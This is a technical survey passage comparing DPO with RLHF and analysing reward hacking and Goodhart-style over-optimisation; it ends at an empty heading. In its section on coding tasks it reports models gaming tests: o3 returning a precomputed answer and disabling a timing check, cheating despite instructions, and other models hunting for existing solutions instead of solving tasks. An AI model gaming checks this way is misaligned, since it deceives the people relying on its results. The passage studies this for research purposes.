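The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every response freely, as in a table. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a language model doesn't meet this condition, because it has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if this condition holds, the comparisons cover the responses well enough to determine all the reward differences, people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry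 model, and both methods reach their optimum.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show that DPO can favour a response that the data leave out. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each and never gives a third. The dataset contains one comparison, which the first response wins. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has a probability of zero, however the model divides the probability between the other two, so the model could give the third response 90% of the time. RLHF can't do this, because the formula multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor, and the third response's reference probability is zero.

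A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, but RLHF and DPO still differ in the same way. RLHF applies the KL penalty to the responses the model currently generates, while DPO's loss includes only the responses in the dataset. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23%, even though that response was not in the data.

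Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to favour the response people prefer in every pair. This condition can fail if the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. Suppose the better response has a reward 2 points higher, β is 1, and the reference policy gives the better response log-odds of −5. The RLHF optimum then gives it log-odds of −3, so it still chooses the worse response about 95% of the time.

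However, DPO agrees with RLHF in this example. If many people compare the two responses, 88% choose the better one, and DPO's loss on these choices is lowest at log-odds of −3. Yang and colleagues count each pair only in the preferred direction. In that case, DPO keeps raising the log-odds without limit, whatever the reference policy. Real datasets often have just one choice per pair, so this is a practical problem, but a tabular reward model trained on the same data would have it too.

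### Head-to-head comparisons

Early comparisons favoured reinforcement learning over DPO. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's responses 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of competitive programming problems before training with either method, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, because it then wrote meaningless code.

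The programming test favoured PPO, which could try new programs and learn from their test results, while DPO had only stored examples of correct and incorrect programs. But PPO needed careful tuning. On another benchmark's introductory problems, a basic version lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the tuned version raised it to 44.4%.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made a cleaner comparison by using the same loss function for online and offline training. This was IPO, which is similar to DPO but uses a squared error. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset. The online version generated new responses during training, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose between them. A larger preference model stood in for people's true preferences. Online training reached a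 higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence.

Online training also produces more varied data, so the team saved everything from an online run, shuffled it and used it for offline training. This helped noticeably on only one of the four datasets. Neither training on responses from a much better policy nor using larger models closed the gap. Incomplete coverage can make DPO fail, as the three-response example proves, but it doesn't explain most of the gap in these experiments.

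A newer comparison, *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found much less difference. It tuned each method separately on Qwen2.5-7B, using the preference datasets HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The win rates below are against the model before preference training, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. RLOO and DAPO are reinforcement learning methods similar to GRPO.

| Method | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Score from a separate reward model, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
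|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (offline) | 84.3% | 6.6 | 69.1% |
| IPO (offline) | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.5% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 74.2% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 9.0 | 69.6% |

Neither the offline methods nor the reinforcement learning methods were consistently ahead. DPO had the lowest score from the separate reward model, but IPO, which is also offline, beat two of the four reinforcement learning methods on that measure.

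The methods may have reached different policies despite their similar win rates. He and colleagues also followed DPO and GRPO through training on HH-RLHF. DPO became steadily better at predicting human choices on new comparisons, while the win rate of its responses rose and then fell. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range they tested. DPO did better than GRPO while both were still close to the reference policy, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found for IPO.

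The prediction that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy therefore failed. The weaker expectation that they produce models of similar quality has held in some experiments and failed in others.

### When responses share parameters

RLHF and direct preference optimisation can give different results when the model is limited in which policies it can represent. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two possible answers. The first answer's reward is 2 points higher than the second's on prompt 1, and 1 point lower on prompt 2. The reference policy chooses each answer half the time, and β is 1.

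People choose the first answer 88% of the time on prompt 1 and 27% of the time on prompt 2. A table can give that answer its optimal log-odds on each prompt, 2 on the first and −1 on the second. A model with one parameter that sets the log-odds for both prompts has to compromise, and DPO matches the average of the two percentages, weighted by how many comparisons each prompt received.

RLHF with an accurate reward model finds the best compromise for the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If both prompts are equally common, as in the table below, the log-odds of this compromise are the average of 2 and −1, or 0.5. The second answer to each prompt in the table has a reward of 0.

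| Policy | Log-odds of first answer | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RLHF | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| DPO, 9 in 10 comparisons on prompt 1 | 1.51 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DPO, 9 in 10 comparisons on prompt 2 | −0.71 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

DPO does almost as well as RLHF when the numbers of comparisons are equal. With either unequal dataset, it does worse than the reference policy on the objective that both methods are supposed to maximise, even though every comparison is sound and training is exact. RLHF would shift similarly if its prompts were equally unbalanced, but developers can choose those prompts freely because the prompts don't need human comparisons.

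Gopalan and colleagues prove the general result that DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best predict people's choices, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If the model can represent the true reward differences exactly, the weights don't matter and DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, the weights affect which policy DPO finds.

The same thing can happen within a single prompt. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the three probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to match people's preference for the first. With β at 1, the probability of the second response, which has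 the highest reward, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward, because keeping the reference policy would score better.

As a remedy, the researchers propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers absorb differences that the model can't represent and that would otherwise distort the policy. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training.

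That result fits their diagnosis, but they didn't compare AuxDPO with RLHF, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between DPO and RLHF comes from limited models. A network with billions of parameters might fit tens of thousands of comparisons closely without the extra numbers, so those numbers could be helping in some other way.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF, DPO or an online version of DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the policy, the reward model or both are too limited. They also construct a case with a sparse reward in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

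### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can decrease even when both responses become less likely. If the preferred response drops from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the loss decreases, but 29 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses.

In a table trained on one pair, the preferred response would always become more likely, because each DPO update would raise its entry, lower the rejected response's entry by the same amount and leave all other entries unchanged. In a network, two similar responses share much of the computation that produces them, so making the rejected one less likely can also make the preferred one less likely.

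*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and finds that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. A language model trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests could become less likely to refuse them. The paper's theory attributes this to preference pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the network. Removing those pairs from the data prevented the failure, which is good evidence for that explanation.

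Likelihood displacement alone probably doesn't explain why online training often does better than offline training. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the original dataset also lost probability in their online runs, though less than in the offline ones. A model that has learned to write better responses than those in the dataset should produce the dataset's responses less often, so a fall in their probability can also mean that the model has improved.

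### Why training on new responses helps

The advantage of online training is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so generating new responses and scoring them with that model adds no new information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and offline training give the same result for any dataset if the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum. With a reference policy, the theorem also requires that the network can represent the best policy DPO could find among all possible policies.

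They then ran an experiment close to these conditions. Pythia models learned to summarise Reddit posts, and the policy and the reward model started from the same network and used the same comparisons. Offline and online training both used DPO's loss with the same settings. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. Online training still had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training across datasets of different sizes.

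Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations:

- Extra training didn't account for the gap, because a second pass of offline DPO failed to match online training.
- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed its win rate, so the sheer quantity of new pairs was probably not the cause.
- Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need a varied dataset.

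Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score finished text, while a policy has to predict at each word which continuations will turn out well. The data may therefore be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that the reward model scores highly, which is a narrower search than one over all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

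If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. They also tried rewarding overlap with a particular human-written summary, so that a perfect judge would have to know the text of that summary and could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in that test.

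The two-word result could also arise because a dataset covers short responses more thoroughly than long ones. The second test is stronger evidence because it kept the summaries long. Both tests used fairly small models on one type of task, but they make this the best-supported explanation of the gap so far. On this explanation, the theorem's prediction can fail even when the two networks are equally expressive, because training on limited data doesn't find the optimum equally well in both cases.

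Online training may not need a separate reward model. He et al. combined ordinary DPO with training on new responses that the model scores using its own implicit reward. This method, Ultra-DPO, won 87.8% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 78.4% on UltraFeedback, more than any other method they tested.

### How much DPO owes to the formula

DPO came directly from the formula for the RLHF optimum and is now one of the main ways to train language models on preferences. As expected, a model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It is less clear whether DPO works because of its exact connection to RLHF.

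Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five training runs for each method. Some variants change the loss function and others drop the reference policy, so many no longer correspond to the original RLHF objective. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, which has no reference policy, was significantly worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO slightly outperformed DPO, scoring 85.8% against 83.9%.

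Five runs could miss modest differences between variants, but if the exact formula were essential, more of the variants that depart from it should have done clearly worse. Much of DPO's benefit may come simply from making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, which nearly all these methods do.

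## The theorem that almost every imperfect reward can be hacked

RLHF, DPO and RLVR all train a model on a proxy for what its designers want. Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. In a 2016 example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that almost no proxy makes reward hacking impossible. The proof shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make that change.

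### When a proxy and a true reward disagree

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is expected return. Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such policies exist, the two rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement. The answer can depend on the environment and on which policies are available to the agent.

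Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it can't rank two policies in the opposite order to another reward. Equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, so it makes no difference which one the agent optimises.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and either cleans each room or leaves it alone. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but half the true reward.

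Even the better proxy fails if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, averages 0.6 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

### Why almost every pair disagrees

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy sufficiently close to it. If two non-trivial rewards never rank any two policies in such a set in opposite orders, they must rank all its policies identically.

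The set of all policies in a finite MDP meets this condition. So does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Ignoring policies that do badly under the proxy therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof relies on return being linear in occupancy. A small change in occupancy changes the return by the dot product of that change and the reward. Each reward therefore has a flat boundary between the changes that raise its return and those that lower it. If two rewards have different boundaries, some changes fall between them and raise one return while lowering the other.

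Suppose an agent can vary two occupancies freely. The true reward is (1, 0.1), but the proxy is (1, 0) because the designer overlooked the small second term. The change (0.05, −1) raises the proxy return by 0.05 and changes the true return by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. Shrinking the change preserves both signs, so a harmful step fits inside any open set, however small. Making the proxy more accurate doesn't prevent this. If the overlooked term were 0.001, the change (0.0005, −1) would still raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

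The disagreement disappears only if the two boundaries coincide, in which case the rewards point in either opposite directions or the same direction. If the directions are opposite, every gain on the proxy lowers the true reward. If they are the same, linearity makes the two rewards rank all policies identically. The only non-trivial safe proxies for the set of all policies are therefore positive multiples of the true reward, with or without potential-based shaping.

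### Finite sets of policies and a correction

A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so they contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite set of policies, every reward has a second reward that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually turns the original reward into its negative. Some pair of policies must tie before their order reverses, and at the first tie the new reward still reverses none of the original rankings.

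In the two-room problem, for example, staying in A earns 1 and staying in B earns 3. Suppose the designer instead sets the reward for B too low.

| Reward for staying in B | Return of always staying | Return of switching in A, staying in B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (true reward) | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The other two deterministic policies stay in third and fourth place. A proxy that gives 2 for staying in B is therefore unhackable for deterministic policies, while one that gives 1.5 is hackable.

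*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly concerns errors in an agent's model of its environment, found that this theorem needs an extra condition. The original required only that at least two policies have different occupancies, but the occupancies must also not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it, which makes it hackable, or produce a tie, which makes it trivial, so there is no interesting unhackable proxy. The same is true for any number of policies on a line, because a change to the reward that reverses one comparison between them reverses them all. The correction is minor, since most sets of policies meet the condition.

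The finite theorem offers little practical comfort. It guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but finding one generally requires knowing the true reward.

### Does the theorem cover neural networks?

The theorem's premise that the set of policies contains an open set is false for language models. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can express form a thin surface within the space of all policies. Every policy on that surface has close neighbours that no setting of the parameters can produce. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open set, only one of which allows an interesting unhackable pair of rewards.

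The conclusion probably still holds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a more general version of the theorem using gradients, which describe how each return responds to small changes in the policy. If some change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, a small step in that direction gives a policy that is better under the proxy reward but worse under the true one. The same argument works for a network's parameters, as long as both returns vary smoothly with them. To rule out such policies, the two gradients would have to point in the same direction at every setting of billions of parameters where neither gradient is zero.

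We can therefore safely assume that a language model's proxy reward is hackable, but we can infer very little from this about what will happen during training.

### Why a hackable reward may never be hacked

Training doesn't search for the most harmful way to raise the proxy. In the example with rewards of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the proxy return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), which raises both returns equally. Even a step in a random direction would have only a 1.6% chance of raising the proxy return and lowering the true one. Following the proxy is therefore harmless at first, and whether the true return later falls depends on the shape of the polytope that limits the agent's choices.

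The theorem also doesn't account for how much the proxy and the true reward differ. If they are within c of each other for every state-action pair, each policy's two returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ), so the best policy under the proxy is at most 2c/(1 − γ) worse than the true optimum. With c at 0.01 and γ at 0.5, such a proxy is almost always hackable, but the loss is at most 0.04, which few designers would worry about.

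Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition even counts cases where a policy does badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true reward, though they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised, which is correct if "safely" means with a guarantee against every path that training might take.

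In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". The theorem doesn't support this claim, because it doesn't describe how training chooses between policies.

### Nine proxies, five of them hacked

An experiment from early 2022 shows the difference between a reward that can be hacked and one that agents do hack. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine plausible but flawed proxy rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward. They also varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

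For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true reward depended on short journey times. Smaller networks let a car they controlled merge onto the highway. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

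One of the Riverraid proxies, which rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, led to a better result. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, so the true reward, the game's score, rose too. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

The theorem can't separate these cases, because none of the nine proxies was a rescaled or shaped copy of the true reward, so all of them count as hackable. It also gives no reason to expect a sudden fall at a particular network size. Correlation with the true reward wasn't a reliable guide either, since Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where that correlation was clearly positive.

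These networks were small by current standards, but later researchers have kept using the same tasks. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with flawed proxies and learned corrections from comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy. Their method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. They note that correcting the reward for a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal performance. A reward with a few corrections is generally still imperfect, and therefore hackable, but the remaining errors may not matter.

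### Measuring hacking from a starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking based on the result of optimisation. The definition uses a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

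This can happen even when the proxy and true rewards are highly correlated. Suppose that 99.99% of a language model's responses have true rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model scores them all perfectly. The remaining 0.01% are all the same terrible response, which has a true reward of −10 but which the reward model scores at 10. On the model's own responses, the mean squared error is only 0.04 and the correlation is 0.98. But if no other response scores as high as 10, the best policy under the proxy always gives the terrible one. A policy can therefore have very high regret (the gap between its true return and the best possible one) even when the reward model's average error on the training data is low.

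Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The correlation is r. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of new to old occupancy, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The formula requires that the new policy only does things the base policy has some chance of doing.

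In the example, always giving the terrible response makes it 10,000 times as common, so χ² is 9,999. Under the formula, the true reward can then fall by at most 10.05 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 9.95. If the response becomes only ten times as common, the true reward can fall by at most about 0.01 standard deviations.

This suggests training with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence between occupancies. RLHF's usual KL penalty instead compares action probabilities. The two penalties can differ greatly in long tasks, where slight changes in each action can lead to very different states. A chi-squared penalty also grows much faster than a KL penalty when the agent does things that were rare under the base policy.

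The researchers tested several penalties on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, on RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
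| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty produced a policy much worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five tasks. In RLHF, where each response is a single action, penalising occupancies is the same as penalising action probabilities, and the two results in the table are close.

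These results support the proposed mechanism, because keeping the agent near familiar states and actions preserved the proxy's usefulness. However, the table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer usually can't measure the true reward, so they can't choose the strength this way.

### Reward hacking on coding tasks

In RLVR for programming, we can see without a theorem that passing the tests can differ from meeting the user's needs. A program that tampers with the tests is useless but passes every time, and an honest attempt may fail despite doing most of what the user needs.

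*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented many such cases. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a large collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. In one case it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing check, so its code appeared extremely fast.

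When METR asked o3 whether that plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the work as research with real consequences.

METR suggests that RE-Bench tasks may have produced more cheating because the model could see the whole scoring program, or because they were harder. The theorem doesn't cover how easily a model finds a hack or how well it can do without one. Human testers faced the same imperfect scores and earned money for doing well, yet METR knew of only one case of similar cheating among them. Humans had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

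*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, found much more reward hacking on ambiguous problems. In some of these, the tests accept only one of several valid answers, and the problem doesn't specify which. An honest solution is then likely to fail, so the proxy and the true reward disagree strongly about responses the model can easily produce. The size of this disagreement seems to matter more than its existence.

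Training can reinforce a hack only if the model tries it, so several experiments have told models about possible hacks before training. In 2025, Anthropic did this through prompts or synthetic documents, then trained a model on coding environments from its production training, and the model learned to hack them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that four smaller open models also learned to hack, whether the information came from the prompt or from earlier training on documents. Explicitly forbidding hacks delayed and reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it. These experiments show that training reinforces hacks a model has been told about, but not how often a model would discover them unaided.

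More recent models still try to cheat. In November 2026, Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*) gave models from Anthropic and several Chinese developers 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. Nearly every model looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. They searched the project's history for later versions, and some also searched the rest of the computer. Gui had already removed the answers and blocked internet access. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work.

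Gui attributes this habit to training environments that accidentally contained the answers. METR similarly points out that its tests give the models no reward, so cheating there must carry over from training. This explanation is plausible, but neither study observed the training. The explanation also goes beyond the theorem, which compares policies by their returns and does not cover how a habit learned in one environment spreads to another.

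### Whether theory or experience did the predicting

Researchers had seen reward hacking in practice before Skalse and colleagues proved their theorem. The bicycle agent that rode in circles dates from 1998. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' results and a 2002 electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. By 2022, researchers had good reason to expect more reward hacking, even without a proof that it was possible.

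If we read the theorem as predicting that training on an imperfect reward will lower the true reward, the prediction failed for four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies. The milder prediction that reward hacking would be common was correct, but for a different reason than the proof gives. The proof relies on disagreements with the true reward that exist even when a proxy is almost perfect. The hacks in these experiments came from large errors, such as giving full marks to a program that tampers with its own tests, and from training that happened to find those errors.

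The theorem is more useful to someone who hopes to prove a simplified reward safe. Leaving out a minor consideration may cause no trouble in practice, but a designer can't prove this by showing that the simplified reward never conflicts with the true one, because almost every simplified reward conflicts with it in some case.

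## The geometry of Goodhart's law and reward over-optimisation in language models

In reward hacking, the true reward often rises with the proxy at first, then levels off or falls. Researchers usually treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Over-optimisation is the period in which the proxy reward still rises but the true reward no longer does.

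Almost every imperfect proxy allows harmful policy changes, but training may never make them. Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope of occupancy measures to explain when an idealised training process will make such changes. Language models show similar curves, in which true reward rises and then falls, though a simpler explanation may account for them.

### How training turns against the true reward

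Suppose the agent in the two-room problem initially chooses its action in each room by tossing a coin. Training then moves its occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Because the starting point is inside the polytope, training can at first move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. This also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°.

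Eventually some occupancy falls to zero, and the path hits a face of the polytope. Because occupancies can't be negative, the path has to turn and follow the face. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing the part of each reward that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, which is the part that potential-based shaping can add. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the table below, the true reward is 1 for staying in A and 3 for staying in B, and each proxy has the wrong reward for B.

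| Proxy reward for staying in B | Angle to true reward | True return at start | True return on reaching an edge | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4° | 2 | 4.20 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 19° | 2 | 4.11 | 4 |
| 1 | 34° | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 68° | 2 | 2.85 | 1.5 |

With a proxy reward of 1.5, the path reaches an edge where the agent never leaves B. After that, the proxy return can rise only if the agent spends more time in A, which lowers the true return from 4.11 to 4. With a proxy reward of 1/3, the agent first stops leaving A and then learns to leave B, which is much worse. A proxy reward of 1 is less accurate than 1.5 but causes no drop, because the path runs straight into the corner where the agent always stays.

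The true return can fall only after the path turns away from the proxy's direction by more than 90° minus the angle between the rewards. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path turns further away as training continues. A fall in true return therefore becomes more likely with more training and less likely with a more accurate proxy.

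### Drops in small decision problems

To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated trees, grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They found policies with value iteration, which computes the values of actions directly from the table, and increased the optimisation pressure by gradually reducing how random the policy had to be.

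In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting cases, the true return rose and then fell. The experiments used no neural network and had no sampling error, so these drops must come from the decision problems and rewards themselves. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew the rewards and includes drops of any size, so it does not estimate how often a proxy written by a person would fail.

In another set of random problems, larger angles tended to come with larger drops, but the angle explained only 8% of the variation. This is because the path taken through the polytope also matters, as the two-room example shows. The number of states made no measurable difference.

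### Stopping before the drop

A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop training before any drop. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × (largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance).

This means stopping once the path has turned by more than 90° − θ. With a proxy reward of 1.5 for staying in B, the path turns by 81° at the edge. A designer who knows that θ is 19° would stop there, because 81° is more than the threshold of 71°, and keep the peak return of 4.11.

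With a proxy reward of 2.5, the path turns by 84°, below the 86° limit, so training correctly continues to the optimum. If the designer knew only that the angle was at most 10°, the limit would be 80°, and training would stop at a return of 4.20, missing the remaining 0.3.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in random problems and largest in grids where the agent could slip off a cliff. Among the cases with a drop, a fitted line suggests that early stopping produced a net gain on average only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible returns.

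The guarantee also requires that the true angle be no larger than θ. If it is larger, stopping early may do no better than training to the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also suggest improving the proxy whenever the stopping rule is met, then continuing to train. They prove that this eventually reaches the true optimum if the bound on the angle shrinks to zero, but they leave most of this idea for future work.

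### One prompt with three responses

For a language model answering a single prompt, the occupancy of a response is its probability. The polytope is then a simplex, a shape with one corner for each response. With three responses, it is a triangle.

Suppose the reference policy gives a poor, a good and an overrated response equal probabilities. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1.2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, an operation called exponential tilting. The table shows the result for several values of 1/β, the inverse temperature.

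| Inverse temperature | Poor | Good | Overrated | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5% | 38% | 57% | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 31% | 69% | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.20 |

At first the overrated response gains probability from the poor one, which does no harm. Once the poor response has almost disappeared, further gains have to come from the good one.

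Karwowski and colleagues' idealised process would move in a straight line to the edge where the poor response has zero probability. The true reward would rise to 0.56 there and then fall to 0.20. Tilting never reaches an edge because every response keeps some probability. Its true-reward curve therefore bends smoothly and peaks lower.

There is an exact condition for when the true reward starts to fall under tilting. A small increase in the inverse temperature changes each response's probability in proportion to that probability times the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds the average. Multiplying these changes by the true rewards and adding them up gives

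rate of change of true reward = covariance of proxy and true reward,

where the covariance is over the responses the model currently gives. The true reward therefore rises as long as the proxy tends to score better responses higher among those responses. In the example, the correlation starts at 0.53, reaches zero at an inverse temperature of about 1.8, and then becomes negative.

This holds for any number of responses and any reference policy. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), strong optimisation shifts probability to an overrated response even though the reference policy gives it a probability of only 2%.

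The covariance can also stay positive, start negative, or change sign more than once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore warns against expecting every imperfect proxy to make the true reward rise and then fall. It cites Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of methods that select among a model's responses, in which the true reward can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

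### Over-optimisation in RLHF

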